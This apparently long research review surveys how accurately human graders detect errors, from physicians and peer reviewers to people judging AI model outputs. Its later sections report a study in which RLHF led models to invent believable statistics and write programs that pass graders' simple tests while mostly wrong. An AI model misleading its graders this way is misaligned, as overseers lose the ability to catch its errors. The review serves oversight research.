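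The physicians were right 78.6% of the time, but their confidence in each verdict averaged 87.5%, about nine points too high. When they estimated their overall score at the end, their estimates were about ten points too low on average. Whether a group of graders looks overconfident can therefore depend on whether they are asked about each verdict or about the whole batch.

They also had real insight into individual decisions, although the differences in confidence were small:

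| Decision | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Urgent case, judged urgent (hit) | 89.0% |
| Non-urgent case, judged non-urgent (correct rejection) | 87.7% |
| Urgent case, judged non-urgent (miss) | 84.2% |
| Non-urgent case, judged urgent (false alarm) | 81.7% |

To allow for the difficulty of the task, Lakhlifi and colleagues used meta-d′, which is the d′ that would produce a person's pattern of confidence if they made perfect use of the evidence behind their decisions. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency, which averaged 0.60. In signal detection terms, the physicians lost about 40% of the evidence behind a decision when they judged how confident to be.

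The physicians' average d′ was 1.77. If all cases were equally hard and the physicians had no bias toward either answer, this d′ would give a metacognitive AUC of about 0.77 at perfect efficiency and about 0.67 at an efficiency of 0.60. The physicians therefore probably had roughly the same AUC as the pathologists. Such an AUC can be respectable given how hard the task is and still be too low for an overseer to rely on. Some graders may also be unable to reach an AUC of 0.8 until they get better at the task itself.

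The more accurate physicians were less overconfident (a correlation of −0.69), but this mostly follows from how overconfidence is calculated, as confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence was unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.07), so the gap was smaller for more accurate physicians. The best physicians were no more confident than the worst, so an overseer could not have found them by asking who felt sure.

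The table also shows that physicians were slightly more confident in their misses than in their false alarms. If graders of model outputs are similar, rechecking their least confident verdicts will tend to turn up false alarms before misses. A grader who never noticed an error may have no reason to doubt the output.

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports a clearer separation between correct and incorrect answers among 113 internal medicine residents. They were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference. They also reached correct diagnoses faster, by 0.37 standard deviations. Time was a weaker signal of accuracy than confidence, but a developer can record it without asking the grader anything.

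### Experience and self-knowledge

*Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti et al., 2005) compared medical students, residents and faculty internists, with 72 in each group. Each participant diagnosed nine difficult cases and rated how likely they were to seek help, which the researchers treated as a sign of low confidence. Whether to seek help is also the decision an overseer cares about.

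*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) gives accuracy and how often confidence matched correctness. Together with the published shares of over- and underconfidence, these figures let us calculate how often each group was confident in its right and wrong diagnoses. The students' accuracy is inferred from the overall average of 40%.

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
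|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | about 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence matched correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Wrong diagnoses they felt confident about | about 7% | about 27% | about 26% |
| Right diagnoses they doubted | about 63% | about 50% | about 46% |

The students were about as good as the faculty at separating their right diagnoses from their wrong ones, though they had a different criterion for feeling confident. The metacognitive AUC, calculated with the short formula above, is between 0.62 and 0.65 for all three groups. The students look best at judging themselves mainly because they knew the cases were too hard for them and doubted nearly all their diagnoses, which were usually wrong.

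A novice grader who asks for help on most outputs may let through fewer confident errors than an expert, while also sending many correct outputs for review. In this study, the faculty would not have asked for help on about a quarter of their wrong diagnoses.

*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) found that experience did help. For each of 50 photographs, medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 33% (chance) to 100%. They then chose to do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat the patient.

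| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 14.8 points | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Link between confidence and correctness | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Link between confidence and the decision to act | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The last two rows give gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, the three values for correctness correspond to AUCs of about 0.53, 0.61 and 0.67. Fleming and Lau warn that gamma can change with a person's general level of confidence, so the comparison is rough.

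These results conflict with those for the pathologists less than they seem to. All of Clayton's participants were fully trained, whereas the clearest gap in dermatology was between students and everybody else. Residents and dermatologists did not differ significantly in how well their confidence tracked correctness. Students were also less accurate, which by itself lowers metacognitive sensitivity. The study included only 14 students and 24 dermatologists, too few to support many further conclusions.

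Only dermatologists differed significantly from residents in the link between confidence and the decision to act. Acting on doubt can prevent a wrong diagnosis from doing harm. Across all groups, participants misdiagnosed 37% of the melanoma cases, but in two-thirds of these errors they still chose a test, a consultation or treatment. They both misdiagnosed and dismissed only 12% of the melanoma cases.

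Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration, or how well clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy. They found little evidence of good calibration at any level of experience; clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others. In some studies, experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, and more than half of the 77 used written cases, which may not reflect how clinicians behave at work.

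In the review, clinicians became more confident when they received extra information about a patient, even if it had no diagnostic value. Someone grading a model's output might similarly feel surer after reading a 20-page report than two pages with the same evidence.

### Feedback

Pathologists and radiologists often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, which may be why experience does so little to help them judge their own accuracy. An experiment by Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) tested whether feedback helps. Medical specialists and students diagnosed three cases, and some then saw the correct answers. On three new cases, those who had seen the answers were better calibrated, and specialists were better calibrated than students.

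Those cases were easy. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar method on 12 harder cases, of which 69 general practice residents diagnosed about 42% correctly. Residents who saw the answer after each case were no better calibrated than the rest. They were less confident in their right diagnoses, but not much less confident in their wrong ones. The difference in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses was 1.2 points on a nine-point scale without feedback and 0.8 points with it. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, but it suggests that feedback can make people more cautious without helping them judge when to be cautious.

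This also casts some doubt on the success with easy cases. People who learn that they are nearly always right can improve their calibration by always rating their confidence high, without getting any better at telling which answers are wrong.

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had interns read 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also received an explanation. All three groups then read 10 more without feedback.

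| | No feedback | Right or wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Confidence out of 10 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Calibration (R²), easy cases | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Calibration (R²), difficult cases | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Feedback made the interns more accurate, but their calibration improved only on the easy cases. Only two cases were difficult, so the absence of an effect there is weak evidence. The calibration measure, R², depends on how closely interns' average confidence followed their average accuracy. A higher R² means that more accurate interns tended to be more confident. This is useful for choosing between interns, but it does not show whether any of them knew which of their own answers were wrong.

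*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured that second ability directly, in an experiment on reliance on AI assistants. On a six-question final test, the mean metacognitive AUC was 0.75 for people who had worked without AI, 0.70 for those who had used AI without further help, and 0.75 for those who had used AI and received feedback meant to improve their self-monitoring. The differences were not significant. Each person's score was very rough because the test was so short, but the averages show no sign that the feedback improved self-knowledge.

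Among the other remedies in the Oxford review, asking clinicians to consider specific alternative diagnoses improved both their accuracy and calibration, but simply telling them to reflect did not help. The equivalent for graders might be to ask them what would have to be true for the output to be wrong, and then have them check whether it is true.

An overseer can correct for poor calibration without changing the grader. If a grader is right 75% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, the overseer can read 90% as 75%, as long as the outputs remain about as difficult as those used to work out the correction. No such adjustment can fix low metacognitive sensitivity, because confidence ratings that are the same for right and wrong verdicts can't be used to tell them apart. The overseer would have to recheck a random sample of confident approvals to estimate how many errors they contain.

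## Planted errors in papers, proofs and code

Most of the evidence on confidence comes from people who judged images or short case descriptions. A grader of a research report, a proof or a program has to follow an argument and notice where it fails. Researchers test this by planting errors in a text, so they know what there is to find and do not need an expert panel to decide whether an error is present.

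### Peer reviewers

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake report of a drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the peer reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The approximately 200 reviewers who replied found roughly a third of the major errors, and 68% of these reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

The same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) published an experiment in which they added eight weaknesses to a real paper. They tested whether reviewers did better when they did not know who wrote the paper, or when they had to sign their reports. Neither made a difference. The 221 reviewers who replied found about two of the eight weaknesses on average, and nobody found more than five.

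The largest experiment tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, on three papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*).

| Experiment | Major errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | about 2 | about 25% |
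| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers noticed biased randomization, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error. It is one of the first things a reviewer learns to check in a trial. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

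Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, reviewed a paper for the *BMJ* without knowing that eight errors had been planted in it. In a later letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh described having listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked.

But the reviewers who rejected a paper reported the most errors, and they should have reported the fewest if early stopping explained most of the low counts. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions reported 30%, and the few who would have accepted the paper reported 17%. In the *BMJ* experiment, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned the biased randomization, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A reviewer who recommends publication has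 no reason to leave out a serious flaw they noticed, so reviewers probably missed most of the errors they didn't report.

### Training and seniority

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the *BMJ*'s attempt to train its reviewers. After reviewing a first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a third got no training.

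| | Self-taught | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found, third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 92% | 84% | 76% |

On the second paper, two to three months after the training, trained reviewers found nearly one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper, the difference was no longer significant. The trained reviewers had not got worse, but the untrained ones had improved, or perhaps the third paper's errors were easier to find.

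The trained reviewers may also have become harsher rather than more perceptive. The study can't rule this out because all three papers deserved rejection, and it included no sound paper to show how often reviewers would wrongly reject one. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Seniority did not help either. In Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), van Rooyen and colleagues compared reviewers' backgrounds with the quality scores of 286 pairs of reviews. Scores fell by about one standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 50. Academic position, a doctorate and the number of papers reviewed each year had no detectable effect. Reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher. These scores measure more than error detection, but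 this result suggests that months of statistical education may help reviewers find errors even though a one-day workshop does not.

Novices can do well when told exactly what to check. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial each assessed one real manuscript, using an online tool based on a reporting checklist. They correctly judged whether the reporting was adequate in 6.4 of nine areas, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual reviewers. The usual reviewers did not have the tool, so the comparison favours the novices. Missing information is also easier to spot than a conclusion that does not follow.

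### Checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are a stricter test of reasoning because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument. In 2003, Annie and John Selden asked eight mathematics undergraduates to judge whether four short arguments proved that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The students' first verdicts were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. After going over the arguments again in an interview, they were right 81% of the time. They evidently knew enough to catch many of the errors but had not used that knowledge on the first reading.

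People can also reject flawed work without finding the flaw. When Lara Alcock and Keith Weber showed 13 students a faulty proof in 2005, six rejected it, but only two gave a valid mathematical reason.

In 2012 Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of first-year undergraduates and research mathematicians as they checked short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, probably to work out the unstated reason why one line should follow from the one before. An invalid proof can consist entirely of true statements, and someone who checks each one separately will accept it. Similarly, checking each figure in a report won't reveal that the figures don't support its conclusion.

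Even mathematicians disagreed about some of these short proofs. In a 2013 follow-up, Inglis, Weber and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians about a single proof in undergraduate calculus, and 73% judged it invalid while 27% judged it valid. Two mathematicians picked at random would therefore agree only 61% of the time. Those who accepted the proof usually still accepted it after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they seem to have had a different idea of how much a proof must spell out, rather than simply having overlooked the problem. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof.

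A developer who pays mathematicians to grade proofs therefore needs to tell them which standard to use. Otherwise, some errors that the graders appear to miss will actually be differences of opinion, as happened with the middle categories of skin biopsies.

In an earlier study, Weber found that eight mathematicians checked proofs differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written them. Graders may similarly give a model the benefit of the doubt if it writes like a colleague.

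### Inspecting code and spreadsheets

In 1978 Glenford Myers had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small program that contained 15. On average they found about a third. Walking through the code in a group was about as effective as testing it on a computer. Pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings got the best results for the effort involved.

In a similar experiment by Raymond Panko in 1999, sixty students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, and in groups of three they found 83%. If each student had an independent 63% chance of catching each error, a group of three would find about 95%. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, or that groups leave out some of the errors their members find.

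Victor Basili and Richard Selby reported in 1987 that professional programmers found more faults by reading code carefully than by running it in either of two kinds of testing. Readers also gave the most accurate estimates of the share of faults they had found.

In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how willing they were to call something a vulnerability.

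### Errors that nobody planted

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, tested people on real errors rather than planted ones, using a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The report contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or results that could not both be true. One table, for example, gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people. The researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures.

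The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies. 62% of the readers found none, though the best reader found 26. Even the most noticeable discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers, and nobody spotted that the figures implied a patient with a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale that runs from 1 to 4.

Readers who had published more papers did only slightly better (a correlation of 0.13), as did those who spent more time (0.22). Published authors who spent at least the median time of 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

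Several things could explain why these readers did so much worse than the peer reviewers. The reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Many of Cole's readers also ignored the instructions, and only 30% said they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables.

The errors had also been filtered, because the report had passed peer review and, after complaints, a second statistical review. Those reviewers had a good chance of removing any error they could easily see. Errors that remain in a model's outputs after training have been filtered in a similar way.

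Contradictions of this kind occur even in research on peer review. In the results of the 1997 abstract on reviewers' backgrounds, older reviewers scored lower, but the stated conclusion is that they produce better reviews.

### Comparison with medical images

Peer reviewers missed about 70% of the planted major errors, and Panko's students missed 37% when working alone. In Garland's studies, radiologists missed about 30% of abnormal chest X-rays, and in US breast screening they miss 12% to 13% of cancers. These rates measure different things, because a reviewer who misses six of nine errors may still reject the paper, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer usually sends the patient home.

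The reviewers' miss rate is closer to that of radiologists if a recommendation to reject the paper counts as catching the errors. In the *BMJ* trial, 30% of reviewers who completed at least two reviews did not recommend rejecting the first paper, compared with 42% of those who dropped out after one review.

Even so, the reviewers had nine chances to notice that something was badly wrong. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, only about 5% would miss all nine. If the paper had just one such error, 71% would miss it. A capable model's report is more likely to have one serious flaw than nine, so the 71% figure is more relevant to checking a model's work.

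The evidence is mixed on whether experts have a larger advantage on errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise. In support, publishing experience made little difference in finding contradictory numbers, which mostly takes arithmetic and patience, while statistical training was associated with better reviews of research methods. But the security reviewers' task required specialist knowledge, and experience still did not reliably help. These studies also used different people, texts and measures. A better test would give experts and novices the same report, with some planted errors that require specialist knowledge and some that don't.

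### Long worked solutions

Most of these experiments used only a few texts, but researchers need many solutions with the errors already marked to study how people and models check the reasoning in AI outputs. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language. Each contains questions with long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts' notes that locate or describe the errors.

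The flaws in the medical questions are mistakes that models really made. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to the graduate-level science questions, and models generated the flawed mathematics. Because the errors are marked, researchers can score graders on identifying the actual error as well as on rejecting the solution.

The researchers mainly tested models from 2024 and 2025 but also collected some human results for comparison. They used another model to check whether each description of an error matched the expert's.

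| What the grader checked | Errors named by human experts | Errors named by the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to medical questions | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences in answers about US law | 59% | 82% |
| Sentences in answers about surgery | 85% | 82% |
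| Sentences in answers about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The human figures are rough. The one for medical questions comes from comparing an individual clinician with a reference standard based on several clinicians. The surgery figure is based on a majority vote of three clinicians and only 39 flawed sentences.

The third row shows how easily people accept bad reasoning when the conclusion is right. People grading a model's work often know the final answer or can look it up, and they may read the steps less critically once the model's answer matches. But the experts agreed poorly with one another on this task, so some apparent misses may be disagreements about what the main error was.

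The clinician's verdicts on the medical solutions illustrate another difficulty. Recchia and colleagues report verdicts as an F1 score, which they calculate with correct solutions as the target:

F1 = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of correct solutions the grader approved, b is the number of flawed solutions the grader approved, and c is the number of correct solutions the grader rejected. The clinician scored 0.55, which is not much better than the 0.44 someone would score by approving all the solutions, of which 62 were correct and 160 were flawed.

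But the score does not show how many errors the clinician missed. A grader who approved all 62 correct solutions and 102 of the flawed ones would score 0.55, with a miss rate of 64%. A grader who approved 40 of the correct solutions and 44 of the flawed ones would also score 0.55, but with a miss rate of 28%. This second grader would be rejecting 116 flawed solutions, although the clinician named the right error in only about 55. An overseer needs to know sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the share of rejections that were for the right reason.

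### The limits of planted errors

The programmer Harlan Mills suggested in the early 1970s that planted errors could also be used to estimate how many natural ones remain. If graders find the same share of both:

natural errors in total = natural errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

Suppose an overseer plants 100 errors, and the graders find 60 of them along with 30 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the graders have also caught 60% of the natural errors, so there were 50 in total and 20 remain. But if natural errors are only half as easy to find, the graders have caught 30% of them, so there were 100 in total and 70 remain.

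Natural errors may well be harder to find than planted ones. People plant the kinds of error they can think of, and reviewers and graders tend to know the same kinds. An altered sentence may also clash with the text around it, which would make the error easier to spot. Recchia and colleagues warn that even errors checked by experts may differ from those of a model trying to deceive its graders.

Planting errors can also change how people behave. Some *BMJ* reviewers discovered that the test papers were based on published articles. Some of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that the papers contained planted errors and looked harder. Planting 14 errors in one paper also removes much of the effect of low prevalence, since a reviewer soon learns that the paper contains many errors.

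A list of planted errors is incomplete if the original text already had errors. Cole's group knew of 37 discrepancies after long study of the stem-cell report, and their readers found two more. Scoring readers only against the original list would have counted those two as false alarms. Anyone who scores graders against such a list should have someone check unexpected flags before marking them wrong.

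A developer can make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that earlier versions of the model made and at least one grader missed. These errors would have the right style and would be known to be able to escape notice, although the newest model may fail in ways nobody has recorded yet.

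## Experiments in which people judge model outputs

Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who grade them, so people may miss more errors in model outputs than in papers or mammograms. To test this, researchers need someone who reliably knows the right answer, and such people become harder to find as models become more capable than experts.

### Testing graders who know less than the model

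Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way to run such tests, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than another, such as giving health advice, where the groups might be laypeople and doctors. The less capable group supervises the model using a method the researchers want to test, such as debate between AI systems. The experts take no part in training and only check the results at the end.

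If models surpass every expert, everyone will be in the laypeople's position. Sandwiching lets researchers find out which methods work while experts can still check the results. Cotra expected that methods that had worked across several fields and levels of human ability would probably keep working once models passed the best humans. Sandwiching can't test that assumption, because there would then be no experts better than the model to check the results.

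One commenter objected that businesses have had this problem for centuries. An owner who knows no law has to judge a contract drafted by a lawyer, and the commenter doubted that anyone had found a good solution.

Experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34% on GPQA, a science test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not reveal the answer. The experts who took the test held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

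Guessing among the four options would give 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer:

share known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

By this estimate, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%. The experts' odds of knowing an answer were about eight times the non-experts', close to the gap between the imaginary expert and novice in the earlier model of difficulty. But the writers tried to write questions that non-experts would get wrong, so the gap on ordinary scientific questions is probably smaller.

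GPQA's model scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. By September 1, 2026, the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%, and the company had stopped testing new models on it. Researchers can still use the experts' answer key to score graders, but the experts no longer know more than the best model. A sandwiching experiment today needs harder tasks, such as the research tasks on which Epoch AI's staff still found every model's results inadequate.

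GPQA also tested whether people could answer questions, which is different from grading a model's answers. Someone who can't answer a question might still notice a flaw in a model's argument, or might be persuaded by a bad one.

### How training for approval affects graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more persuasive. People judged the model's outputs from before and after this training without being told which were which.

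In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The graders' decisions were checked against the verdict of several readers with no time limit in the reading task, and against an average of 34 tests per problem in the programming task.

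The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward based on people's judgements of answers to this particular task or one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Graders in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

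Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it greatly changed the graders' verdicts. Wen and colleagues count approval as the positive verdict, so their "false positive rate" is the miss rate reported below.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
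| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Miss rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Miss rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Graders' miss rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task when the model was trained with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3 points on the programming task. After the task-specific training, graders were right only 41.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

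If graders had simply become readier to approve, they would also have approved more of the correct outputs. The figures allow a rough check. Suppose the number of correct outputs stays the same, and count everything per 100 outputs. Then:

change in misses = (change in approvals + change in wrong verdicts) ÷ 2

For programming, this gives 14.35 more approvals of wrong programs and 14.3 more approvals overall, so practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reading reward, 8.4 of the 9.4 additional approvals went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, graders approved 10.8 more wrong answers but only 6 more answers overall, which means they approved about five fewer correct ones. Graders had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

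### Why wrong answers became more convincing

A model can earn the same reward for a wrong answer that looks right as for a right answer. This problem does not arise in radiology, because tumours do not adapt to the people who read the scans.

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it invented believable statistics. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it had sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the error.

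The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the graders wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the grader's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so graders relied on testing instead of following the logic. They contained fewer of the mistakes graders look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

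When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers calculated miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in misses was not just due to training removing the easy questions from the count. After training, the model gave new wrong answers to the same questions, and people found them more convincing.

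The graders tried just as hard after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the training. On the reading questions, they also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, which would make these mistakes harder to find by rechecking only the verdicts they were unsure about. But the payment scheme discouraged them from answering "50%", so their confidence ratings are only a rough measure of how sure they were.

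There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to current models. The models tested had about seven billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. A stronger model can more often earn approval by being right, but it may also be better at constructing a convincing wrong answer, so it is hard to predict whether the effect would shrink or grow. The programming reward was also unusually easy to exploit because it copied the graders' shortcut. Running all the tests would make it much harder to exploit.

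Another commenter on Cotra's proposal had suggested that researchers could create the less capable group by giving capable people too little time, and the time limits in Wen and colleagues' experiment in effect did this. Wen and colleagues did not compare graders of different ability, so their results don't show whether experts would have been misled less by the trained model.

They did test an automated detector, a small classifier run on the model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect (an AUC of 0.993) at identifying bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the models in this experiment, it did little better than chance. Errors that researchers train into a model, like errors planted in a paper, may be a poor guide to errors that arise by accident.

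### Medical chatbots: three groups of graders

Cecil and Freedman (2026) compare graders with different backgrounds in *Beyond Majority Vote*, although they did not design the study for that purpose. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers checked the answers section by section, and GPT-5 then checked the sections that contained claims.

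Where these verdicts conflicted, the researchers asked medical experts to decide from their own knowledge and fact-checkers to decide from published evidence. By either group's decisions, an individual grader had caught only about a fifth of the errors.

| | AI researchers | Students | Medical professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, by the medical experts' standard | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Errors caught, by the fact-checkers' standard | 35% | 23% | 11% |
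| Flags that the medical experts' standard confirmed | 90% | 89% | 80% |

The people with the most medical training caught the fewest errors, most likely because the AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. Non-experts still did poorly on GPQA with web access, but its questions were written to make searching useless. Many questions from patients can be looked up, and a grader who looks them up may do better than a more knowledgeable one who doesn't.

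This is weak evidence against the value of medical expertise itself, because the groups were small and judged different, non-random selections of answers. A fair test would separate the effect of training from the effect of searching by giving everyone the same answers and requiring a randomly chosen half of each group to find a source.

The 20% figure also probably understates the graders' ability. Their instructions said that many, if not most, sections would be accurate, which may have made them reluctant to report errors. The instructions also told them not to check references, but the medical adjudicators could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that adjudicators judged wrong had a comment about a citation.

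The adjudication favored people who reported errors. Medical experts gave a first verdict, and those who had seen no error or were unsure then read the earlier comments and reconsidered, assuming the comments were correct. The share of verdicts that reported an error rose from 65% to 85%. But the experts had reported a major error in 35% of cases before reading any comments, so differences in definition can't explain all the misses.

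GPT-5 caught 71% of errors by the medical experts' standard and 80% by the fact-checkers', and about 90% of its flags were correct. Its comments had influenced the adjudicators, which biased these results in its favour. In new runs whose comments nobody had seen, it still caught a median of 67% and 74% respectively.

Before adjudication, when Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 only on sections where the human graders all agreed, just 2% of its flags counted as correct. A developer who trusted the graders would have rejected a useful error detector because it found errors they had missed.

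Graders also rated each answer as a whole, but many errors did not show up in these ratings. For answers with one or two sections, all containing errors, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". Preference labels are usually based on a similar overall judgement.

Annotators of another medical dataset also missed errors. Cecil and Freedman took 65 sections that these annotators had passed but GPT-5 had flagged, and medical experts found errors in 51 of them. Some of these errors were minor or outside what the annotators had been asked to check.

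### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, to judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. The participants first pointed out whatever problems they noticed, then went through a list of questions based on a schema that classifies 20 error patterns into seven categories.

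Without the list, all ten scientists noticed that the model had misinterpreted something in a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as a wrong author or journal, and did so because their own name was wrong. With the list, eight identified such errors according to the researchers' table, although the researchers name only five in the text.

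The list helped little with errors of understanding, which the scientists had mostly noticed already. It helped most with details that anyone could look up if they thought to. A developer might therefore get more from its experts by having someone else check the references.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the list, because no group reread the answers without it. No one identified all the errors, so the share the scientists missed is unknown. The study also used a fairly small open model, and current models may invent fewer citations.

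Martin-Boyle and colleagues give an example in which a scientist recognised that the model had left out an important earlier test, while a model developer recorded only that information was missing. The developer was classifying the scientist's written feedback, so the example does not compare expert and non-expert graders or show what the developer would have noticed alone.

### Experts checking an AI judge

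When developers use a model to grade other work, its verdicts need checking too. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people check an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's ratings and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own ratings.

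The researchers changed some of the judge's ratings by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. The experts knew that the judge could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its ratings. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the judge's sound ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

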